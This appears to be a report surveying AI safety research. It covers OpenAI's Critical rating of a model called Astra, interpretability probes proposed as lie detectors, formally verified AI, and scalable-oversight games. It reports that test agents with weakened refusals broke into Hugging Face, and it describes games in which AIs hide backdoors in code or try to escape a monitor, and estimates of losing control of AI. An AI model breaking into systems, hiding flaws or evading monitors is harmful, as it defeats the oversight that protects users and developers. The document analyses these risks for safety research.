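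On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, its first model to reach that level. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the finding and calls Astra the most capable model the company has released broadly. So a Critical rating doesn't prevent a release if OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough. Astra's safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and limits on who can use its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits these limits will also block some legitimate work to fix security flaws.

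OpenAI also said, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But the agents were in an internal test with their refusals weakened, so those safeguards were not in place. This supports the rule that a Critical model needs protection during development.

The framework's main weakness is that OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs many of the tests, decides whether its own safeguards are adequate and can change the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework just as Astra approached the top level. In OpenAI's favour, it announced a finding that was bad for business, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. It also planned to have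 government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model, though what they could establish would depend on their access.

MIT can claim credit for adversarial training and the mislabelling experiment, since both papers were written entirely by MIT researchers. The Preparedness Framework belongs to OpenAI, and its link to MIT is Madry, a professor on leave. He may well have brought the habit of defining a threat in advance and testing for the worst case, but that habit is common throughout computer security. The framework also has nothing like the precise limit *S* that made the 2017 method work. OpenAI announced the Astra finding about two years after Madry had moved on from Preparedness, during the five months he was away from the company.

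## Physics methods for reading neural networks

Anyone with white-box access can read every number in a neural network, but the numbers aren't labeled. Max Tegmark's group studies trained networks much as a physicist would study an unfamiliar object, by measuring it, looking for a few quantities that describe its state, guessing the law that connects them, and disturbing the object to test the guess. ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max* includes a 2020 paper on recovering formulas from tables of data, and the group has since looked for formulas inside networks.

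The group hopes to find the variables that neural networks compute with and the procedures that combine them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the ultimate aim as turning those procedures into programs that people can formally verify.

The group mostly measures activations. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its activations. In Meta's Llama-2 models, released in 2023, the list is 4,096 to 8,192 numbers long. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the group looks for recognisable arrangements of these points.

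### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world. They gave Llama-2 the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activations on the last token of each name. Then they fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to predict latitude, and does the same with other weights for longitude. The best weights *W* minimise

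$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

where *Y* holds the true coordinates and *A* the activations. The second term discourages large weights, which would let the probe fit accidents in the data. Gurnee and Tegmark did the same for dates, and tested every probe on names it had not seen. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion weights. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

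| Names | Number | Probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Location | 0.911 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Location | 0.864 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Location | 0.359 |

A more flexible probe, which could bend and stretch the map, raised the worldwide score only to 0.926.

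A probe can score well even if the model recorded only which country a place was in, because the probe could learn where each country is and put every city near the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore refitted the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. The share rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out, while guessing would give 50%. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the geometry, and say a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

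A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, they found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they held one of these neurons at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a song, film or book was written. Changing that one neuron's value could change the decade the model predicted.

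### True and false statements

If activations also distinguish true statements from false ones, overseers might be able to catch a model asserting something that it represents internally as false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and recorded the activations at the end of each one. They averaged the activations for the true statements (*μ*⁺) and for the false ones (*μ*⁻), and took the difference:

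$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

A new statement's position along the direction *θ* predicts whether it is true. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations as true or false.

Such a probe might only have learned which text is likely. Negated statements help rule this out, because "France" is the most likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements.

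Marks and Tegmark then added *θ* to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. A score of 0 meant no change, and a score of 1 meant that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In the model with 13 billion weights, a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. Directions found by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52 with the same data, although these probes classified the Spanish statements about as well. An overseer who judged a probe by its accuracy alone could therefore monitor a direction that has little influence on the model.

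The direction for likely text predicted truth poorly but still scored 0.70 and 0.54, which does not fit this account well. This may be because truth and likelihood were closely correlated in the Spanish statements, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open.

They also say that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate what is true from what people commonly believe. This is a serious limit for a lie detector, because overseers would most want one for questions whose answers they don't know.

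*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how the direction forms. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model that can distinguish true statements from false ones will predict the next token better. But widely repeated errors also appear together, so a direction that formed this way might well track common belief.

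### Weekdays on a circle

A straight line suits latitude but not weekdays, because Sunday is next to Monday. Engels and colleagues found that several models arrange the days in a circle. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training minimises

$$\|x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_0$$

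Here *x* is the list of activations, *E* determines which directions to use and how strongly, and *D* is the dictionary. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The last term counts the directions in use, which adds a penalty for each one. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the model has neurons, which matters because of superposition.

Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions and examined what each group rebuilt. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two older open-weight models, they found groups for weekdays and months that formed circles in calendar order. With Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, day *α* is at the point

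$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Adding *β* days means turning the point through *β*/7 of a full circle. Saturday is day 5, at an angle of 257.1° and coordinates of about (−0.22, −0.97). Two more days add 102.9°, which brings the point to 360°. This is the same position as 0°, with coordinates (1, 0), so the answer is Monday. If the days lay on a straight line, the answer would be 7, and the model would need another rule to return to 0.

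Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 similar questions about months. They then replaced a model's position on the circle with the position for another day and set the rest of that layer's activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

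Even a model that uses the circle may not compute by rotating around it. Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, according to the title of recent work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) cite in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" move towards Sunday, as if the circle recorded time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between the days mean anything.

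Gupta and colleagues studied the circle of points that represent weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a time of day moved a weekday's point by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. When they pushed the point halfway to the next day, the hour the model predicted for an event changed by about a minute at most. An equal push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to infer what a model does from the shape of a plot.

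### Addition on several clocks

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tried to explain how language models add two numbers, from start to finish. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which they examined most closely, got 80.5% right.

They describe the model's representation of a number *a* with one straight line and four circles:

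$$B(a) = \Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T=2,5,10,100}$$

The cosine and sine appear once for each *T*, bringing the total to nine numbers. Each circle works like a clock with *T* hours. For 27 + 38, the ten-hour clock starts at 7 and moves forward 8 hours to 5, the last digit of the answer. The two-hour clock shows that the answer is odd, and the hundred-hour clock puts it near 65. The smaller clocks correct the final digit, so a slightly inaccurate reading of the largest clock needn't make the answer wrong.

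To test whether the model uses these quantities, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one number in a sum, then replaced the activations for that number with values from their formula. They measured how far this restored the original answer. The formula scored 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size.

They could also follow the calculation through the network. Components that copy information between tokens bring both numbers to the end of the sum, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build the same kind of representation for the answer, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into a token. But Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know exactly how the middle layers combine the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses the identity

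$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

but they couldn't isolate that step. The formula also did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Other researchers argue that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, and one model may well use both.

### Sudden learning and smooth improvement

The idea of addition on a clock came from research on grokking, which is when a network suddenly improves long after it seems to have finished learning. For example, a small network trained on part of a table of clock sums, such as 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock, soon memorises those sums but fails on the rest of the table. If training continues for much longer, the network may suddenly start getting the other sums right too.

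In 2022 Ziming Liu, Tegmark and colleagues linked grokking to how a network represents numbers, and found that the networks that generalised had arranged them in a circle. The same circle works for every sum, while memorising requires separate details for each one, so training that penalises large weights can eventually favour the circle even though memorising is faster.

Even these tiny networks don't all work the same way. Some add the angles, as on a clock. Others use a method that Tegmark and his co-authors called the Pizza, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers. Testing only the answers wouldn't reveal which method a network had learned.

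Grokking is sudden, but a language model's average error falls smoothly as companies add computing power. Eric Michaud, Liu, Uzay Girit and Tegmark tried to reconcile the two in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that a model's ability consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help with a great many tokens and others with very few, and the *k*-th most common one matters for a share $p_k$ of them:

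$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The zeta function *ζ* makes the shares add up to 1. Training produces the common skills first, because they reduce the error most. Let Δ be the extra error on a token when the model lacks the skill it needs. After *n* skills, the average error is

$$L_n = L_\infty + \Delta\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; L_\infty + \frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

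where $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain if the model had every skill. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its size *N*, the removable error falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For *α* = 0.1, a model ten times as large would have about 21% less of it. If data is the limit and each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, *n* grows more slowly than the amount of data *D*, and the removable error falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. Ten times the data would then remove about 19%.

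If this is right, a smooth curve is the average of many small jumps. A company could predict its next model's average error accurately without knowing which new abilities the model would have, including dangerous ones. The weak point is that the power law for error follows from an assumed power law for how often skills are useful. This moves the question from the network to the text it learns from, where it may be easier to answer. The theory also assumes that skills are independent, which later work by the group makes harder to accept.

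### Do sparse autoencoders help?

Probes can only find concepts that a researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders became popular because they produce a dictionary without starting from a list of concepts, so they might reveal something nobody expected. The group has contributed to these methods and published some of the clearest evidence against relying on them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels, Tegmark and two co-authors compared classifiers trained on the directions that autoencoders find with classifiers trained on the original activations. They chose conditions in which autoencoders ought to help, such as very few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoder classifiers did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. A single autoencoder direction distinguished acceptable from unacceptable English sentences more accurately than one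 dataset's official labels did, but simpler methods could also find the bad labels.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes other problems. Its 29 authors come from companies, universities and non-profits, and include Tegmark, Michaud and Stephen Casper. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a version that an autoencoder had rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million directions, the model's error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Engels and colleagues found separately that much of what autoencoders miss can be predicted from the activations, so it isn't just random noise. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text also generally lack a good direction for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chatbot conversations have one.

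Autoencoders can still be useful despite this evidence, since they led Engels and colleagues to the weekday circles. They seem better suited to suggesting things to investigate than to monitoring a known danger, for which a simple probe takes fewer resources and often works as well.

### Building networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to design a network so that people can read it. Liu, Tegmark and colleagues did this with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition. An ordinary network has an adjustable weight on each connection and a fixed curve at each neuron, whereas a KAN has an adjustable curve on each connection and adds the results at each neuron. If a KAN learns to calculate sin *x* + *y*², a researcher can recognise its two curves as a sine wave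 and a parabola and write down the formula.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are appealing for science, where the answer may be a short formula. In *KAN or MLP*, Runpeng Yu and colleagues (2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. The ordinary networks generally did better, except at representing formulas. Language probably can't be reduced to a short formula, so KANs are unlikely to let people read how a chatbot works.

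A network might also be easier to understand if it did fewer things. Tegmark and Daron Acemoglu both favour AI built for one purpose, and *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), by Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, examines how hard it is to make. Their experiments on an artificial task showed that a network can need broad training to learn a narrow skill when that skill depends on simpler ones, which the broad training also teaches. A model for legal work might likewise need to learn many things unrelated to law.

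Developers can also make a narrow AI system by training a general model and removing the skills it doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share parts of the network, so engineers can't always delete one without affecting others. Deleting components could still work better than training a small model to copy a large one. The study doesn't rule out narrow AI, but it suggests that a company can't make a safe legal assistant just by leaving hacking material out of the training data or removing hacking skills afterwards.

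### What would certify a frontier model

Sharkey and colleagues admit that the field is far from achieving most of its goals. Researchers have no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, the thing autoencoders are supposed to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that they don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description either. The group's own experiments also used models far smaller than today's leading commercial models.

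Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Prediction on arbitrary inputs would be a reasonable standard for a safety certificate, but the group's work on language models is nowhere near meeting it. The group has found mechanisms that contribute to particular behaviours, while a certificate has to cover anything else the model might do. An explanation that predicted 99.9% of an agent's actions would still miss ten in 10,000. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took many thousands of actions, and a few bad ones might be the only ones that matter.

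To show that these methods can certify a frontier model, researchers would have to write a description of its mechanisms that is complete enough to predict its behavior by itself. People outside the team would then choose the test tasks, including some designed to elicit rule-breaking, and compare the predictions with the model's behavior. The description should yield more accurate predictions of violations than those of a team that had studied only the model's outputs. It should also identify the inputs it doesn't cover, so that an operator could keep them from reaching the model.

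Researchers could try this on addition first. GPT-J gets about one in five sums wrong, and a complete account of how it adds should let them predict which sums it will get wrong and what answers it will give.

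## Proving AI safe, and measuring oversight of stronger systems

Max Tegmark hopes that interpretability research will eventually let people turn what a network has learned into ordinary code, so that a computer can prove the code is safe. Where no such proof exists, people will have to rely on supervision, often by AI systems weaker than the ones they supervise. Tegmark's group has tried to measure how well such supervision works.

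### The argument for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only guaranteed way to control a system smarter than its makers. Such a system might persuade people, fake evidence or exploit a flaw that every tester missed, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. A checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the checker for Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python. In formal verification, a proof shows that a program meets a written specification. People would need to understand the specification and trust the checker, but they wouldn't need to understand the program, the proof or the AI that wrote them.

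Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four jobs: discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They would leave the specification to people, with AI helping them notice omissions, and give the rest to AI. Computer chips would run a powerful program only if it came with such a proof. Chips could also require a steady supply of digital tokens, so a regulator could shut down an AI system by withholding them.

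The deployed program would generally not be a neural network, because networks are too messy to verify. One AI would learn how to do the task, and either it or a second AI with access to its weights would rewrite that knowledge as code. This is the least developed part of the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI able to put all its own knowledge into code might already have to be as capable as a person, which some researchers would consider too late. Two years later, in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that a larger share of a network's knowledge can be extracted as the network becomes more intelligent. The plan depends heavily on this conjecture being true, since otherwise the most dangerous systems would be the hardest to convert.

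They base their claim that nothing weaker than proof is enough on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every case the axioms allow has a proof. They reason that if a computer's safety has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is sound for a mathematical description of a computer, which has a finite number of states, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. A system could therefore be safe even if nobody ever managed to prove it. Just 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

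### Guaranteed Safe AI

The later proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is broader and more cautious. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and two others from MIT, Joshua Tenenbaum and Tan Zhi-Xuan. They want developers of the riskiest systems to provide a quantitative guarantee, which would have three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of what the AI system's outputs would do to the world.
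- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other drivers. The specification would be a set of ranked rules. While the car drove, monitors would check that the model's assumptions still held, and a backup system with a shorter list of rules would take over if they didn't.

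Unlike a reward function, a safety specification is something a system can satisfy completely, and then it has no reason to optimize further. This removes some of the pressure that drives omitted attributes to their minimum in the proxy theorem. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification can also leave things out. They rank specifications from 0, meaning no specification, to 7, meaning one that encodes everything people might want in every context. Engineers already write specifications for narrow properties, such as a robot not hitting anything. Nobody knows how to write one that stops a chatbot from giving harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next.

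### A correct program with the wrong answer

Even a simple specification can leave out something important. One task in the benchmark that Tegmark and his colleagues later built is to write a program that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of ones and zeros. The specification requires the output to be a list of ones and zeros whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. It defines a list's value as the first digit plus twice the value of the rest.

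This definition puts the ones digit first, so 1, 1, 0 means 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Most people write binary numbers the other way round, so to them 110 means 6. A user who doesn't know this might ask the program to add 110 and 1, expecting 7. The program reads the inputs as 3 and 1 and correctly returns 4 as 0, 0, 1, which the user reads as 1.

The proof is valid and the program has no bugs, but the program has told the user that 6 + 1 = 1. The specification also sets no limit on running time, and a program that added a million useless zeros to the end of every answer would satisfy it. The proof doesn't cover a faulty chip either. A programmer would probably notice these problems in a few minutes, because addition is familiar and the specification is a few lines long. A specification for an agent that runs a power grid would be much longer, and no one could compare it with an answer they already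 knew.

### Does a proof reach the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the most detailed case against these proposals. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, but people want guarantees about the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, but their guarantee covered only bugs in the code, not the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

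Agustin Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, objected that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This is a fair reading of Dalrymple and colleagues. But Tegmark went further in an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, where he said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics".

A limit on probability is still only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model, then it will meet it in the real world for *n* steps with a probability of at least

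$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With *ε* at 0.1%, this is only 37% after 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99% over 10,000 steps, *ε* would have to be about one in a million. For agents that act as often as those at Hugging Face did, a useful guarantee would need an extremely accurate model, and someone would have to know how accurate it was.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they say that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That justifies writing the model down, but not calling the result a guarantee. Second, they argue that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker because the AI's model might exist only in its weights, where nobody could audit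 it. A proof would also have to cover every plan an attacker could try, since only one needs to work.

Revisions to physics are a smaller problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a safety proof would still be relevant after physicists changed their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories seem completely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

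People are harder to model than physics. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by one of its proponents, asked how anyone could specify that an AI won't exploit human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do, without estimating how likely each one is, and proving that the system is safe whichever of them happens. That works for a car approaching a pedestrian, whose speed is limited, but it works badly for a chatbot, because some user could turn almost any advice into a disaster. If the list included every possible reaction, a chatbot might be provably safe only if it never answered.

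The proponents have a stronger case for proving narrow properties. Dickson points out that predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a whole human body, while in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader of his essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something easier, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers might be able to build that, but the proof would cover only the pathogens they had specified. In his first response to Dickson, Omohundro accepted most of the specific points but disagreed with the conclusion, because he expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade and AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

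There is also a limit that better models can't remove. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. Under these definitions, no system can be all three. One example, in the style of Alan Turing's work on computability, is a program that queries the system about whether that same program will run forever, and stops only if the answer is yes. A safe system can't answer yes, because the program would then stop and make the answer false. A person who trusts the system can therefore work out that the program runs forever, but the system can't give that answer, so it fails to match human ability. The definitions are very strict, and a system that occasionally had to withhold an answer could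 still be extremely useful.

### How well AI writes verified programs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI could do the two jobs that Tegmark and Omohundro considered hardest, writing the code and proving it correct. They call doing both from a formal specification "vericoding". The team, from MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation, collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. They tested nine language models, usually giving each one five attempts at a task, with the checker's error messages provided after each failure.

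| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | Tasks that at least one model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

The success rates leave out specifications that failed quality checks, and about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which the team scored separately.

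Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worse in Lean because most of their Lean training was in mathematics rather than software. Dafny and Verus also fill in many steps of a proof automatically. Verus is harder than Dafny because its proofs must handle details of real machines, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them.

Progress has been fast on an older test, in which the program already exists and the model only has to help prove it correct. One model solved 68% of the tasks in June 2024, and the best single model solved 89% in 2025. Tegmark's talk cites a rise from 68% to 96%, but the 96% counts every task that at least one of several models solved.

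The tasks are small, and most have solutions of under 100 lines. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful answers by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model had proved something other than what the task's author intended. The checker can't detect this because it checks answers only against the specification.

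### What cheaper proofs change

AI has improved quickly at machine-checked mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that one system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 and another proved 82.6% in 2022. By August 2025, according to Bursuc and colleagues, Seed-Prover could prove 78.1% of past mathematics olympiad problems that people had translated into formal language. Research has also moved towards larger software. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark and another in which models complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing codebase.

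By 2026, a shortage of proofs was a weaker objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan than when they published it. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because the theorem is the specification. Mathematicians know what they want to prove and can usually state it in a few lines. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI agent to behave well. Even if AI could find any proof instantly and for free, the program that adds 6 and 1 to make 1 would still meet its specification.

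AI may also make specifications somewhat easier to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose them, criticise them and find cases where two versions give different results. A person who saw that one version turns 6 + 1 into 1 would know to reject it. People would still have to decide the harder cases, and they disagree about values as well as facts.

Making proofs easier to produce should help most where the specification is already easy to write. People have proved an entire operating system kernel correct, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark's team is now applying vericoding to the messaging app Signal. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which would make it harder for someone to steal an AI model, or for a model to break into another company's systems. Such proofs would improve security without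 requiring anyone to define harm.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wants to work on defining AI safety precisely. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers and longtime MIT professors. The third, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. RESI takes cryptography as its example. People used to invent codes, break them and patch them, until researchers defined security precisely and designed methods that met the definition. The comparison is encouraging, but cryptographers can define a secret message without settling what is good for people. The institute has not yet chosen leaders for its working groups.

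### When a weaker system supervises a stronger one

A 300-line program can reliably check a proof, however intelligent the system that wrote it, but most supervision requires judgement. Engels, Baek and two colleagues (2025), including Tegmark and all from MIT, studied this kind of supervision in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The researchers treated it as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to evade the overseer.

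They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

A model's skill at one game isn't the same as its general capability, *g*, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They related the two with a line that is flat at both ends:

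$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ a model can't play the game, and above $g_2$ extra capability doesn't help. In between, each point of capability adds *α* points of skill. They tested this on a game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can stop on 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, so a model that plays this way can't improve. The results roughly followed the curve, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

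They then had language models play four games closer to real oversight. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general capability were 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player working against them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
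| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a program with a hidden flaw | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI system from escaping | Monitors improve, opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. The other low figures are less surprising than they seem. In Mafia and Wargames, overseers gain a lot from being more capable than their opponent, so they also lose a lot from being less capable.

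### Supervision in stages

Overseeing a much stronger model might be easier in small steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted model and supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

In an example not from the paper, the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Each point of capability adds one point of skill, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent.

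| Steps | Overseer's lead in skill at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are safer, but more of them must succeed, and here four steps is best. If the overseer had no advantage against an equally capable opponent, one step would be best, because each extra step would have at most a 50% chance of success. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should design oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability than the opponent does. The success rates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, and they keep falling as the capability gap grows.

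The arithmetic also assumes that an opponent becomes trustworthy once the overseer has beaten it. In the game of Mafia, catching the hidden player doesn't make that player honest. A company would have to correct whatever the overseer found before giving the stronger model the next job, and the games don't test that step.

### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games could eventually be used to estimate the probability that a superintelligent system will escape human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton supported the first atomic bomb test after he and his colleagues put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000.

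They also consider what happens if the same gamble recurs at intervals of *τ*, and any failure is permanent. The time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p_c)}$$

where $p_c$ is the Compton constant. If $p_c$ were 1% and the gamble came every month, this would be 69 months, or less than six years. At 0.1% it would be about 58 years, and a company could gain as much by taking the 1% gamble every ten months instead of every month. The formula is useful for showing that the number of gambles matters as well as the risk of each.

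The games' results are not estimates of $p_c$. In Wargames, for example, the overseer fails 90.6% of the time, but in a story where another language model narrates and decides who wins. The chance of losing control of AI also changes with what companies build and how closely they watch it, whereas whether the atmosphere would ignite depended on fixed physical laws.

### How far the games resemble supervision

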